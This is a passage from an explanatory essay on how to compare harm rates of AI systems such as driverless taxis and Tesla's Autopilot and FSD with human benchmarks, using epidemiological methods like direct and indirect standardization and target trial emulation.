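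None of these rules counts the crashes that drivers prevented by taking over. The harm rate of a supervised system therefore measures the system and its supervisor together, and it could rise if a fleet replaced its safety drivers with less attentive ones, even if the software stayed the same.

A rule for counting crashes also doesn't determine who is to blame. Widen and Koopman (2023), in *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, propose that state law specify when responsibility passes from the computer to the human driver. Their companion paper, *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles* (2023), proposes barring courts from finding the human negligent during part of the takeover. Under that rule, a crash in that period could count against the system in court, even if a statistic based on who had control at impact counted it as human driving.

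Drug researchers often try several rules for attributing events to a drug and see whether the results change. Dusetzina and colleagues counted heart disease for up to six months after a patient changed treatment, then repeated the analysis with a three-month limit and with an intention-to-treat rule, and got similar results each time. In the reporting checklist in *The reporting of studies conducted using observational routinely collected health data statement*, Langan, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) ask researchers to justify their time window and how they attribute events to a drug. Anyone publishing a harm rate for a system that hands over control could reasonably do the same.

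### Medicine's remedies, translated

One remedy is to choose a better comparison group. In several observational studies, women who took hormone replacement therapy had less heart disease than women who did not, but a large randomized trial found more cardiovascular events among women who started it. *Core Concepts in Pharmacoepidemiology* (Her, Rouette and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers often blame the contradiction partly on how the earlier studies compared users with nonusers. It recommends an *active comparator*, meaning another treatment that doctors give for the same reason to similar patients. For a driverless taxi, this could be a human-driven taxi answering requests in the same area at the same hours, instead of the average driver. Tesla's *Article 39* partly follows this approach by comparing the company's system with manually driven Teslas that have active safety features.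 The cars are similar, but the roads may not be. An active comparator still fails if the new option gets the easier cases within the shared group.

Her and colleagues also recommend following people from their first use. People harmed early by a drug tend to stop taking it, so long-term users are the ones who tolerate it well. A study of a companion chatbot's current subscribers would similarly miss people who had a bad first month and left.

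A *target trial* is the randomized experiment that researchers would run if they could. They write down its rules, then follow them as closely as possible with existing records. Baumeister, Leiva‐Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Target Trial Emulation in Observational Research*, stress the importance of "time zero", when a person meets the entry rules, gets a treatment and starts being followed. For taxis, the plan might look like this:

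- **Eligible uses:** ride requests that the driverless service could accept under its own rules.
- **Options compared:** sending a driverless car or a human driver.
- **Time zero:** the moment the company assigns the ride.
- **Outcome:** a police-reportable crash before the passenger gets out.
- **Counting rule:** intention-to-treat, whoever is driving at the end.

Fixing time zero prevents analysts from classifying trips by how they ended. If they count only trips that the AI completed without a handover as AI trips, they exclude those in which the AI got into trouble and handed over just before a crash. The remaining AI trips then look safe because of how they were selected. A target trial avoids this error, but it cannot remove the effect of unmeasured risk factors, as Baumeister and colleagues acknowledge.

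*Negative controls* can help detect those factors. A negative control is an outcome that the treatment cannot affect but the suspected bias can. Flu vaccines cannot prevent deaths in summer, so if vaccinated people also die less often in summer, they were probably already healthier. For driverless cars, a candidate is being hit from behind while waiting at a red light. If this happens to them less often per hour of waiting than to human-driven cars, their streets are probably safer.

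Good negative controls are hard to find, however. NHTSA notes that automation can contribute to a crash even when the car is stationary, presumably by stopping somewhere awkward. In Espeland's figures, 24% of the same-direction sideswipes in which another vehicle hit a car with no safety driver happened while that car was picking up a passenger. Where the car stops could affect that number, so these crashes would make a poor control. US rules also no longer require reports of many minor crashes in which another vehicle hits an automated car.

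Random assignment is the strongest remedy. A ride company with both driverless and human-driven cars could randomly assign one or the other to each request that either could serve. If crash rates were close to those found for Waymo and human drivers (1.28 and 4.06 per million miles), 5 million miles in each group would produce about 6 and 20 crashes, a difference that would rarely arise by chance. At five miles per trip, that would take a million rides per group. A hospital could similarly randomize which eligible scans its software reads first.

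Randomization can also correct for users' choices about when to use AI. A carmaker could, with drivers' consent, make its driver-assistance feature unavailable on randomly chosen days and compare all driving on those days with all driving on other days. Drivers' reasons for switching the feature on would no longer bias the comparison, because it would include the miles they chose to drive without it.

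Random assignment protects a comparison only if analysts keep each use in its assigned group. Hammad and colleagues warn that confounding can return when patients drop out of the two groups at different rates. Handovers and canceled rides could have the same effect. The result also applies only to eligible uses. Similarly, Ajabnoor (2026) notes in *Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked* that drug trials' strict entry rules often exclude the kinds of patients doctors see every day.

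### Where the analogy with medicine breaks down

A doctor may choose a drug because a patient looks frail and never record that reason. The reasons of a self-driving car operator are much easier to recover, because its software needs explicit rules about where and when a car may drive, and the company can log every rule, change and declined request. Adjusting for the operator's choices should therefore be easier than adjusting for a doctor's, at least for people who can see the logs.

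Outsiders often cannot adjust for deployment conditions. The US crash form includes a question on whether the car was within its operational design domain, but NHTSA lets companies request confidentiality for the answer. In 2026 the agency also declined to require a more detailed breakdown of those conditions, saying it would complicate the form unnecessarily.

A user's reasons for switching a system on are as hard to observe as a doctor's reasons for choosing a treatment, and perhaps harder. A car can record the speed, road and weather, but it may not record that the driver was tired, late or nervous about the next junction. Later methods of sensitivity analysis can estimate how strong such hidden factors would have to be to explain a result, but they cannot identify them.

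Strict eligibility rules also leave some conditions with no AI data, a problem that is less common when doctors choose treatments. Some diabetic patients still got olanzapine, so researchers could compare them with diabetic patients on other drugs. But an operator that never sends its cars out in snow has no AI miles in snow to compare. Statisticians call this a lack of *overlap*, and better records of the operator's reasons cannot fix it.

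## Standardizing rates to the same conditions

When two systems have both worked in the same conditions, analysts can *standardize* their harm rates to remove the effect of their different deployment mixes. They either recalculate each system's rate for one common mix or calculate how many harms a benchmark would have caused on each system's own mix. The modern history of both methods begins with a dispute about sanitation in Victorian England.

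In 1842 the reformer Edwin Chadwick published a report arguing that filthy surroundings were killing people early. His evidence included the average age at death, which ranged from 17 for laborers in Manchester to 52 for gentry in rural Rutland, as Hanley recounts in *Edwin Chadwick and the Poverty of Statistics* (2002). Chadwick also used this measure to compare districts.

The average age at death depends heavily on the share of young people in a place. Suppose that in each of two towns, 30 of every 1,000 children die each year, at an average age of 5, and 20 of every 1,000 adults die, at an average age of 50. If children make up half of the first town and a fifth of the second, the average age at death is 23 in the first and about 38 in the second. The second town looks far healthier, though the risk at each age is the same in both.

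The actuary F. G. P. Neison made this objection to the Statistical Society of London on January 15, 1844, four weeks after the society heard Chadwick's case. He calculated what each district's average age at death would have been if its people had the same ages as London's. He also remarked that one could apply the same death rates to different populations. Keiding and Clayton (2014), in *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies*, identify these methods as direct and indirect standardization, and say Neison apparently developed both over Christmas. Actuaries had calculated expected deaths in the 18th century, but Keiding and Clayton found no evidence that Neison knew of that work.

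Neison used the indirect method in an 1851 study of heavy drinkers. His records covered about 6,100 years of life, in which 357 people died. At the death rates of the general population, only 110 would have died, so the drinkers died at 3.25 times the expected rate. He blamed alcohol for the difference, although some of the drinkers may have been poorer or sicker to begin with.

### The two formulas

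As before, $r_i$ is a system's harm rate in stratum $i$, $n_i$ is its exposure there and $d_i$ is its number of harmful events. *Direct standardization* applies the system's own stratum rates to a common deployment mix, in which stratum $i$ has share $s_i$:

$$R_{\text{direct}} = \sum_i s_i r_i$$

This is the formula for the crude rate, with the common mix of work in place of the system's own. It estimates what the system's harm rate would be if it did that mix, regardless of whose mix it is.

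*Indirect standardization* works the other way round. It applies the benchmark's stratum rates, $b_i$, to the system's own exposure, which gives the number of events to expect if the benchmark had done the system's work. Dividing the actual events $O$ by the expected events $E$ gives the *observed-to-expected ratio*:

$$\frac{O}{E} = \frac{\sum_i d_i}{\sum_i n_i b_i}$$

A ratio of 0.8 means the system caused 20% fewer harms than the benchmark would have on the same work. The ratio applies only to the work the system actually did. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers this way, applying human crash rates to the places where its cars drive.

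Both formulas assume that uses in the same stratum are comparable, an assumption statisticians call *conditional exchangeability*. If system A's "easy" uses are easier than system B's "easy" uses, standardizing by these two strata does not adjust for that difference.

### How the choice of strata can reverse a verdict

In 1882 the Danish statistician Harald Westergaard gave a striking example of what happens when analysts leave a condition out. He wanted to know whether Danish doctors died younger than other men. Between 1815 and 1870, 341 doctors died in his records. He calculated the expected number twice, once from national death rates at each age and once from separate death rates for Copenhagen, the provincial towns and the countryside. Keiding and Clayton reproduce his figures:

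| | Doctors' years of life | Deaths | Expected from national rates | Expected from rates for the type of district |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen | 7,127 | 108 | 98 | 156 |
| Provincial towns | 9,556.5 | 159 | 143 | 183 |
| Countryside | 4,213.5 | 74 | 60 | 53 |
| All | 20,897 | **341** | **301** | **392** |

Doctors had 13% more deaths than expected from the national rates, but 13% fewer than expected from the rates for each type of district. The results differ because doctors spent about 80% of these years in Copenhagen and the towns, where men of any profession died younger. Comparing doctors with the national rates therefore made the danger of living in a city look like a danger of practicing medicine.

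Analysts could judge a driverless fleet that works only in city centers unfairly in the same way. If they adjusted for the hour of day but used human crash rates from the whole country, they would blame the fleet for the ordinary risks of city traffic.

Westergaard advised dividing the data until further division no longer changes the result. This check is sensible, but it can detect only recorded conditions, and each division leaves fewer events in every stratum. Passing it also doesn't make the final total a fair summary of the strata. Doctors in Copenhagen had 31% fewer deaths than their neighbors, while those in the countryside had 40% more, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce. The overall figure therefore understated the mortality of country doctors relative to their neighbors.

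### Systems A and B on a common mix

This section applies each method to the same data from two invented systems, A and B. A causes 2 harms per million easy uses and 10 per million hard uses, while B causes 1.5 and 8. But 90% of A's uses are easy, compared with 40% of B's, so A has the lower crude rate, at 2.8 harms per million uses against 5.4 for B.

Suppose that people doing the same job cause 4 harms per million easy uses and 12 per million hard ones, and that 60% of their uses are easy. Taking the human mix as the common one, the directly standardized rates per million uses are:

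- **System A:** 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 = **5.2**
- **System B:** 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 8 = **4.1**
- **People:** 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 12 = **7.2**

After standardization, B's harm rate is 21% lower than A's, and both are well below the rate for people. B's rate would also be lower than A's if any other mix of work were applied to both, by 0.5 per million if all the work is easy and up to 2 per million if all of it is hard.

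The choice of mix matters much more when each system is safer for a different kind of use. For example, if system C causes 1 harm per million easy uses and 12 per million hard ones, its overall harm rate is lower than B's only when more than eight ninths of the uses are easy. A hospital or taxi company choosing between them should therefore use the mix of work it plans to give them, since an average mix could lead it to choose the wrong system.

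The choice of standard population can change how disease rates in two places compare. *Rates and Rate Standardization*, a chapter by the statisticians Breslow and Day for the International Agency for Research on Cancer, compares stomach cancer in Iceland and the Japanese prefecture of Miyagi. The recorded rate kept rising with age in Iceland but fell among the oldest people in Miyagi, so Iceland looks worse relative to Miyagi when the standard population has more old people. Breslow and Day recommend that investigators use a published standard population instead of making up their own, so that different studies are comparable.

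Direct standardization can also be done by weighting individual uses, which is called *inverse probability weighting*. Together, A and B had 20 million uses, of which 13 million were easy and 7 million hard. A handled 9 million of the easy uses, so each of those counts 13/9 times. It handled only 1 million of the hard uses, so each of those counts seven times. A's 28 harms become 18 × 13/9 + 10 × 7 = 96, or 4.8 per million pooled uses, which is exactly its directly standardized rate for a mix that is 65% easy. Weighting is useful when there are too many conditions for a simple table, because a statistical model can estimate the probability that each use went to A. The weights also reveal a weakness, since the adjusted rate depends heavily on A's 10 harms in hard conditions, which now count as 70.

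### Splitting the gap between two crude rates

Standardized rates show which system is better under the same conditions. They do not directly show how much of the difference between two crude rates came from the operators' choices. The American demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to calculate this in 1955. With $w_i$ for each system's deployment mix, her method splits the gap into two parts:

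$$R_B - R_A = \underbrace{\sum_i (w_i^B - w_i^A)\,\frac{r_i^A + r_i^B}{2}}_{\text{mix part}} + \underbrace{\sum_i (r_i^B - r_i^A)\,\frac{w_i^A + w_i^B}{2}}_{\text{rate part}}$$

The mix part multiplies the difference in each stratum's share of use by the average of the two systems' rates there. The rate part multiplies the difference in rates by the average share. For A and B, the steps are:

| | Mix part | Rate part |
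|---|---|---|
| Easy conditions | (0.4 − 0.9) × 1.75 = −0.875 | (1.5 − 2) × 0.65 = −0.325 |
| Hard conditions | (0.6 − 0.1) × 9 = +4.5 | (8 − 10) × 0.35 = −0.7 |
| Total | **+3.6** | **−1.0** |

B's crude rate is 2.6 per million higher than A's. Its harder work added 3.6, and its better performance took away 1.0. (The unrounded figures are 3.625 and 1.025.)

Kitagawa used averages so that neither system served as the standard for the other. The rate part would be −0.65 with A's mix as the standard and −1.4 with B's, because B's advantage is larger in hard conditions and B has more of them in its mix. Averaging the two mixes gives −1.025, which equals the difference between the systems' directly standardized rates when the common mix is 65% easy.

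Kitagawa's method is especially useful for tracking one system over time. In the earlier example, A's harm rates fell by a fifth but its share of easy use dropped to 70%, and the crude rate rose by 0.72 per million. The method splits that rise into +1.44 from the harder mix and −0.72 from the better software. A company that published these two numbers each quarter would keep readers from mistaking an expansion into harder work for a decline in safety.

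However, the split is only as good as the strata. If B's hard uses also involve worse weather than A's, and nobody recorded the weather, its effect is counted in the rate part and looks like a fault of the system. The arithmetic also doesn't show why the mix changed. A company might take on harder work because it improved its software, in which case the two parts have a common cause.

### How the indirect method ranks the worse system first

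Indirect standardization uses the same human rates of 4 and 12 per million, but applies them to the work that each system did:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harms in easy conditions | 9 × 4 = 36 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| Expected harms in hard conditions | 1 × 12 = 12 | 6 × 12 = 72 |
| All expected harms | 48 | 88 |
| Observed harms | 28 | 54 |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | **0.58** | **0.61** |

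A has the lower ratio, so a reader who ranks the systems by ratio will choose A, even though it has the higher harm rate in both conditions. The calculation is correct, and the analysts adjusted for the right condition, used the right benchmark and recorded every harm.

The explanation is that an observed-to-expected ratio is itself a weighted average, and the weights differ from one system to the next. In easy conditions, A causes 50% as many harms as people and B causes 37.5% as many. In hard conditions the figures are 83% for A and 67% for B. B does better each time, but both systems improve on people much less when conditions are hard. The weight on each stratum is its share of the *expected* harms. Easy conditions account for 75% of A's expected harms and only 18% of B's:

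- **System A:** 0.75 × 0.50 + 0.25 × 0.83 = 0.58
- **System B:** 0.18 × 0.375 + 0.82 × 0.67 = 0.61

A's ratio mostly reflects its performance in conditions where AI does well compared with people, while B's mostly reflects conditions where AI does less well. The ratios still depend on the deployment mix that the adjustment was supposed to remove, because the mix affects the weights.

Breslow and Day give a similar invented example with two groups of workers. The first group's deaths are 50% of the expected number at ages 20 to 44 and 200% at ages 45 to 64. The second group's figures are higher at both ages, at 67% and 300%. But its overall figure is lower, at 144% compared with 170% for the first group, because a much smaller share of its expected deaths is at the older ages.

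The ratios for A and B still correctly compare each with people on the same uses. A caused 20 fewer harms than people would have caused on its 10 million uses, a reduction of 42%. B caused 34 fewer on its own 10 million, a reduction of 39%. A's service had a slightly larger percentage reduction, but B's avoided many more harms because there was more harm to avoid. These figures don't show how A would have done on B's work.

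The observed-to-expected ratio is also much better than comparing a system's crude rate with the overall human rate. A's crude rate of 2.8 is 61% below the human 7.2, which exaggerates its advantage, while B's 5.4 is only 25% below. In 1972 the epidemiologist Olli Miettinen showed how to split such a comparison into two factors. A's crude ratio of 0.39 is its observed-to-expected ratio of 0.58 multiplied by 0.67. The second factor is 0.67 because people would also have had a third fewer harms than usual on A's easier mix. For B it is 1.22, because B's work was harder than people's usual work. An operator or its critics can learn a lot about a single fleet from these two factors, but it is a mistake to compare A's observed-to-expected ratio of 0.58 with B's 0.61.

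This error is easy to make when statisticians turn the ratio back into a rate, because the result looks like a rate for a common mix. They multiply the ratio by the benchmark's crude rate, which gives "indirectly standardized rates" of 4.2 harms per million for A and 4.4 for B. A's rate for the human mix is higher, at 5.2 per million.

#### When the two methods agree

The direct and indirect methods give the same answer if a system's harm rate is a constant multiple of the benchmark's in every stratum. If A halved the human rate in both conditions, its ratio would be 0.5 whatever work it did. Breslow and Day cite a 1959 result by the statistician H. Silcock on when the methods differ substantially. For that to happen, the system's mix must differ from the common one, its ratio to the benchmark must vary between strata, and the strata where it does extra work must tend to be the ones where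 its ratio is unusually high or unusually low.

System A meets all three conditions. It does extra easy work, where its ratio is low, so the indirect method makes it look better, giving 0.58 instead of the 0.72 found by dividing its direct rate by the human rate of 7.2. System B does extra hard work, where its ratio is high, so the indirect method makes it look worse, giving 0.61 instead of 0.57.

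AI systems are likely to meet these conditions more often than groups of people do. People make many of their mistakes because they are drunk, tired or distracted, and software is not. A driverless car might therefore have a bigger advantage over people late on a Saturday night than on a weekday morning. It might also have trouble with things that barely bother a human driver. Its ratio to the human benchmark would then vary from stratum to stratum, which is when the ratios of two fleets stop being comparable. The simplest check is to calculate the ratio for each stratum before adding the strata up.

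### The same problem in hospital death rates

Hospitals have dealt with this problem for decades, because their patients differ and health services want to know which hospitals have too many deaths. Pouw, Peelen and colleagues (2013), in *Hospital Standardized Mortality Ratio*, give an example of two hospitals that provide identical care. Each admits 5,000 patients a year. In both, 3% of urgent patients and 4% of non-urgent patients die, compared with 6% and 2% nationally. The hospitals differ only in their share of urgent patients, which is 20% at one and 80% at the other.

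The hospital with few urgent cases has 190 deaths against 140 expected, a ratio of 136 on the usual scale, where 100 means as many deaths as expected. The hospital with many urgent cases has 160 deaths against 260 expected, a ratio of 61. The crude death rates, 3.8% and 3.2%, are much closer together, so the adjustment has magnified a difference that it should have removed. Direct standardization gives both hospitals the same score.

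These numbers are extreme, since few hospitals have a higher death rate among routine patients than among emergencies. Pouw and colleagues tested how much the problem matters in practice, using 61 Dutch hospitals with ratios between 68 and 132 in 2009. They kept each hospital's observed and expected death rates for urgent and non-urgent patients, but replaced its share of urgent cases with the average for all 61. The ratios changed by less than one point on average, and the largest change was 5.5%. The 15 hospitals with significantly fewer deaths than expected and the seven with significantly more all stayed in their categories.

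The changes were larger when the researchers replaced the mix of *comorbidity* (patients' other illnesses). Eight hospitals moved to a different category. One hospital's figure rose from 95 to 123, and it fell from 23rd place to 57th, although the top five stayed the same. Breslow and Day likewise say that the two methods usually give remarkably close results.

This evidence is only partly reassuring for AI. Pouw and colleagues changed one condition at a time and tested two of the nine in the Dutch model, so the full effect could be larger. More importantly, Dutch hospitals do fairly similar work. Urgent cases made up 60% to 68% of admissions in half of them, and 38% to 76% across all of them. AI operators can choose far more lopsided mixes, such as driving that excludes freeways or a service with only adult users. The researchers found that the distortion grows with the difference in mix.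 When they gave each hospital the comorbidity mix of one other hospital instead of the average, they could move 35 of the 61 into a different category.

#### Yule's warning and five requirements

In 1934, the British statistician Udny Yule argued that when statisticians compare several groups, they should give each stratum the same weight in every group. Indirect standardization doesn't do this, so he concluded that it was "only safe for the comparison of single pairs of populations", such as one group of workers and the general public.

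In *Can we trust the standardized mortality ratio?*, Roessler, Schmitt and Schoffer (2021) tested such objections formally. They listed five requirements that any fair measure of hospital mortality should meet, then used algebra to check whether the observed-to-expected ratio meets them. The answer depends on whether the benchmark is *external* (taken from other data) or *internal* (the average of the hospitals being compared).

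| Requirement | External benchmark | Internal benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| A higher death rate in any group of patients always raises the score | Met | Violated |
| The mix of patients does not affect the score | Violated | Violated |
| The size of the hospital does not affect the score | Met | Violated |
| Hospitals with equal death rates in every group get equal scores | Violated | Violated |
| A hospital that is at least as good in every group, and better in one, always ranks higher | Violated | Violated |

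The two hospitals with ratios of 136 and 61 violate the fourth requirement, and systems A and B violate the last.

The extra failures with an internal benchmark arise because a large hospital helps set the average it is judged against. The same could happen with AI companies. Suppose operator X handles 5 million easy uses at 4 harms per million and 5 million hard uses at 10 per million. Its only competitor, Y, handles 5 million easy uses at 2 per million and no hard ones. The industry average is then 3 per million in easy conditions and 10 in hard ones, where X is the only operator. X has 70 harms against 65 expected at those averages, a ratio of 1.08. If X's harm rate in hard conditions doubles, it has 120 harms against 115 expected, and its ratio falls to 1.04.

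Roessler and colleagues recommend external benchmarks for this reason. Human performance is an external benchmark, so comparing AI with people avoids the strangest results. Ranking driverless fleets against their own average would not avoid them, particularly while one company drives most of the miles.

Their proof shows that these failures can happen, but they did not measure how often. How much the failures matter depends on how different the hospitals are, which the Dutch data address.

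Official statisticians have responded by keeping the ratio but restricting its use. *Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI)* (2026) gives observed and expected deaths for the trusts that run England's public hospitals, covering patients discharged between April 2025 and March 2026. The 2015 edition, from the Health and Social Care Information Centre (HSCIC), says trusts may use the ratio to compare themselves with the national baseline, but calls ranking trusts by their ratios inappropriate. The current SHMI guidance page keeps that rule. The May 2026 edition compares a high ratio to a "smoke alarm", a reason to investigate that proves nothing by itself. AI regulators could treat observed-to-expected ratios the same way.

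### When to use the indirect method anyway

Indirect standardization is the right way to compare one system with one benchmark on the work the system actually does. A city deciding whether a driverless fleet has made its streets safer needs to know how many crashes human drivers would have had on the same trips. The fleet's hypothetical crash rate on a national mix of roads is of little use for that decision. Pouw and colleagues note a similar argument about hospitals, that the indirect ratio suits a societal perspective, which concerns the patients a hospital actually serves, while a direct ratio is more relevant to patients choosing between hospitals.

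It is also the only option if nobody knows which stratum each harm belongs to, because the formula needs only the total number of harms. When British statisticians studied the falling birth rate in 1905, English records did not give the mothers' ages. The statisticians could still calculate an expected number of births by applying Swedish birth rates at each age to the number of Englishwomen of that age. A chatbot company might similarly know how many conversations it has with each age group, but receive complaints that don't mention the user's age. Without the stratum of each harm, however, nobody can check whether the ratio is constant across strata.

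Direct standardization can also be unstable when numbers are small, because it can give a large weight to a stratum where the system has rarely been used. Breslow and Day describe an invented group with 20 deaths and only one person over 85. If that person had survived, the direct method's ratio to the general population would have dropped from 1.24, worse than the general population, to 0.78, better than it. The indirect ratio would have dropped only from 0.91 to 0.87.

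System A has the same problem to a lesser degree. The standard error of an observed-to-expected ratio, which measures its likely chance variation, is usually calculated as $\sqrt{O}/E$. For A this is $\sqrt{28}/48$, or 0.11, which is 19% of its ratio. The standard error of A's direct rate is 1.3 per million, or 25% of the 5.2 rate, and nearly all of it comes from the 10 harms in hard conditions. An analyst with little data may reasonably accept some bias in exchange for an estimate that varies less by chance. This argument weakens as a fleet grows, because more data reduce the chance error but not the bias.

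Direct standardization becomes impossible with many conditions. Ten conditions with four levels each make more than a million strata, most of them with no harms and many with no uses. Hospital statisticians therefore use a regression model to estimate each patient's risk, then add up the risks to get the expected deaths. The Dutch researchers fitted their model to about 4 million admissions. Pouw and colleagues suggest comparing the resulting ratios only within groups of similar hospitals, such as small regional ones. For AI, this could mean comparing robotaxi fleets in dense cities only with one another.

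An analyst can also compare two systems by using one as the benchmark for the other, which is the only pairing that Yule considered safe. Applying A's harm rates to B's work gives 4 × 2 + 6 × 10 = 68 expected harms. B had 54, or 21% fewer. Applying B's rates to A's work gives 21.5 expected harms, and A had 28, or 30% more. B does better in both comparisons, but the percentages differ because they describe different work. Each comparison requires stratum rates from only one operator, plus the other's total harm count and deployment mix.

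## Driver assistance that people switch on for easier roads

Supervised driver assistance is software that steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. Tesla has sold two such systems. Autopilot dates from 2015, and for years Tesla recommended it only for freeways. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also handles city streets, turns and traffic lights.

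Drivers can switch driver assistance systems on and off several times in one trip. Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, points out that drivers often switch Autopilot off to change lanes or prepare for an exit, when crashes are more likely, and that some features don't work in rain or snow. The system can therefore be in use for the easier miles even within one trip on one road.

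### Adjusting Autopilot's record for freeway driving

In 2018 Tesla began publishing quarterly reports of the average distance between crashes with Autopilot and with manual driving. It counted a crash if an airbag or other active restraint deployed. From July 2018 to March 2021, Autopilot had 43% fewer crashes per mile than manual driving with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. Tesla did not publish the number of crashes, the total miles or any breakdown by road, so outsiders could not calculate crash rates for each type of road.

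Goodall took the missing numbers from two other studies. In the first, MIT researchers recorded 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot, mostly around Boston. He treated roads with speed limits of 55 mph or more as freeways, and these accounted for 93% of the Autopilot miles but only 30% of the manual ones. In the second, researchers filmed 3,500 American drivers in their own cars between 2012 and 2014. These drivers crashed 2.01 times as often per mile off freeways as on them. They did 28% of their driving on freeways, and Goodall used that share as the common road mix.

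Let $R$ be a crude rate, $p$ the freeway share of its miles, and $k$ the ratio of the non-freeway crash rate to the freeway rate. The freeway rate $f$ is then

$$f = \frac{R}{p + (1-p)k}$$

In the first quarter of 2021, Autopilot's crude rate was 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles. Dividing by 0.93 + 0.07 × 2.01 gives 22.3 on freeways, and multiplying that by 2.01 gives 44.9 elsewhere. On the common mix, Autopilot's rate becomes 0.28 × 22.3 + 0.72 × 44.9 = 38.6. The manual rate rises only from 48.8 to 49.5, because manual miles already had nearly the common mix. Autopilot's advantage in that quarter falls from 51% to 22%.

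The adjustment reduces Autopilot's average advantage over all 11 quarters from 43% to 10%. In two quarters of 2019, Autopilot's adjusted rate was higher than the manual rate.

Goodall also adjusted for age, using a survey of 424 Tesla owners. Fewer than 1% were under 25, compared with 12% of licensed American drivers, and drivers under 25 crashed almost three times as often as those aged 40 to 54. Adjusting Tesla's crash rates to match the national age mix raised them by about 11%. This adjustment affects comparisons between Teslas and other cars, but not between Autopilot and manual driving, because he applied the same correction to both. The survey doesn't show whether the owners who used Autopilot most were older or younger than the rest.

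### How much depends on one borrowed ratio

The 10% figure relies on the ratio of 2.01, which covers any crash that caused an injury, about $1,500 of damage or a sufficiently hard jolt. Goodall judged this group of crashes closest to Tesla's definition, but Tesla counted only crashes that set off an airbag or another restraint. The filmed drivers had 26 airbag crashes per 100 million miles off freeways and 29 on them, a ratio of 0.9.

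Changing the ratio changes the result a great deal. If $k$ is the same for Autopilot and manual driving, the common mix cancels out when one adjusted rate is divided by the other:

$$\frac{\text{adjusted Autopilot rate}}{\text{adjusted manual rate}} = \frac{\text{crude Autopilot rate}}{\text{crude manual rate}} \times \frac{0.30 + 0.70k}{0.93 + 0.07k}$$

The last column below is a new calculation that applies this formula to the average crude rates for the 11 quarters. Only the 10% figure is Goodall's own result. The last row uses the ratio for manually driven Teslas in North America in 2025, based on crash data by road type that Tesla has since published.

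| Crashes used for the ratio | Freeway crashes per 100 million miles | Crashes elsewhere per 100 million miles | Ratio | Autopilot compared with manual driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbag crashes, filmed drivers | 29 | 26 | 0.9 | 47% lower |
| Severe crashes, filmed drivers | 160 | 293 | 1.8 | 15% lower |
| Severe and police-reportable crashes, filmed drivers | 386 | 776 | 2.0 | **10% lower** |
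| All crashes, filmed drivers | 955 | 3,231 | 3.4 | 30% higher |
| Airbag and other restraint crashes, Teslas in 2025 | 21 | 75 | 3.5 | 34% higher |

Autopilot and manual driving come out equal at a ratio of about 2.3. With the airbag ratio, the adjustment makes Autopilot look slightly better than the crude rates do.

Higher speeds make freeway crashes more severe, which is a reason to expect a lower ratio for worse crashes. Goodall made this point about an earlier adjustment by the writer Brad Templeton, who had used death rates. But the filmed drivers covered about 35 million miles, which at these rates means only nine or ten airbag crashes, about three of them on freeways. With so few crashes, the true airbag ratio could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 3.6. Even the ratio of 2.01, from about 230 crashes, has a rough 95% range of 1.4 to 2.9, which would put Autopilot anywhere from 29% better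 than manual driving to 15% worse.

The 2025 ratio deserves more weight than the nine or ten because it comes from more than 12,000 crashes of nearly the right kind. It suggests that Goodall's adjustment was, if anything, too small. However, Tesla's "highway" class covers limited-access roads, while Goodall based his freeway shares on speed limits. In Tesla's figures, 46% of manual miles were also on highways, and using that share instead of Goodall's 30% reduces the last figure in the table from 34% higher to 14% higher. It is still unclear whether Autopilot raised or lowered the crash rate in those years.

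### How Tesla revised its old figures

In January 2023 Tesla replaced its past crash figures, saying it had found events in which no restraint deployed, crashes it had counted twice, and invalid or duplicated mileage. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (Goodall, 2023) compared the new figures with the old ones, recovered from an internet archive. The revision lowered Autopilot's crash rate by 3.6% on average, with changes in individual quarters ranging from a 10.8% decrease to a 12.7% increase.

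The benchmark changed much more. Tesla had originally split manual driving into two groups, with and without active safety features. The revision replaced them with one group, "not using Autopilot technology", whose crash rate was close to the old rate without those features. For the first quarter of 2021, the old rates were 48.8 crashes per 100 million miles with the features and 102.2 without them. The new combined rate was 101.6.

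This is odd, because automatic emergency braking comes on by default at the start of every drive. Goodall calculated that driving without active safety features would have to account for 86% of all manual miles in the second quarter of 2020, which he chose because its split was the most even. He considered several explanations, such as missing data or an unusual classification of the features, but could not confirm any. In 2025, Teslas built without the features drove less than 1% of manual miles in North America, though Tesla may have defined the group differently by then.

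For the same 11 quarters, revising the benchmark increased Autopilot's apparent advantage from 43% to 62%. With Goodall's road adjustment, the revision would increase it from 10% to about 40%. Changing the benchmark therefore affected the estimate about as much as adjusting for freeways.

### Tesla's 2026 evidence for FSD

Tesla has since published much better data. It wants the European Union to approve FSD under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle-approval law, which allows exemptions for new technology, and it has prepared an online "evidence dashboard" to support its case. The main comparison covers North America from January to October 2025. It counts "major collisions", in which an airbag or another single-use restraint deployed, on four classes of road. Tesla's figures for FSD and for manual driving with active safety features are:

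| Road class | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | FSD: major collisions per million miles | Manual: major collisions per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63% | 46% | 0.118 | 0.213 | 45% lower |
| Arterial (main through roads) | 11% | 10% | 0.144 | 0.459 | 69% lower |
| Urban collector (busy local roads) | 22% | 33% | 0.383 | 0.760 | 50% lower |
| Local access | 4% | 11% | 0.597 | 0.999 | 40% lower |

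Across the four road classes combined, the crude rate is 61% lower for FSD than for manual driving. Direct standardization to the manual mix of roads reduces this gap to 48%, and indirect standardization reduces it to 49%. The two methods give similar results because FSD's advantage doesn't vary much between the road classes where most driving takes place.

For FSD, the adjustment removes about a fifth of the crude difference in crash rates, compared with about three quarters in Goodall's study of Autopilot. One reason is that people also use FSD in cities, so its mix of roads is closer to that of manual driving.

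In the same data, one adjustment works in Tesla's favor. Highways fell from 68% of FSD miles in 2024 to 63% in 2025, which Tesla attributes to a major software release. FSD's crude rate of major collisions fell by 20% between those years. If drivers had used FSD on the 2025 mix of roads in both years, the rate would have fallen by 29%. The shift to harder roads therefore hid part of the drop in risk, whether FSD improved or something else made the later miles safer.

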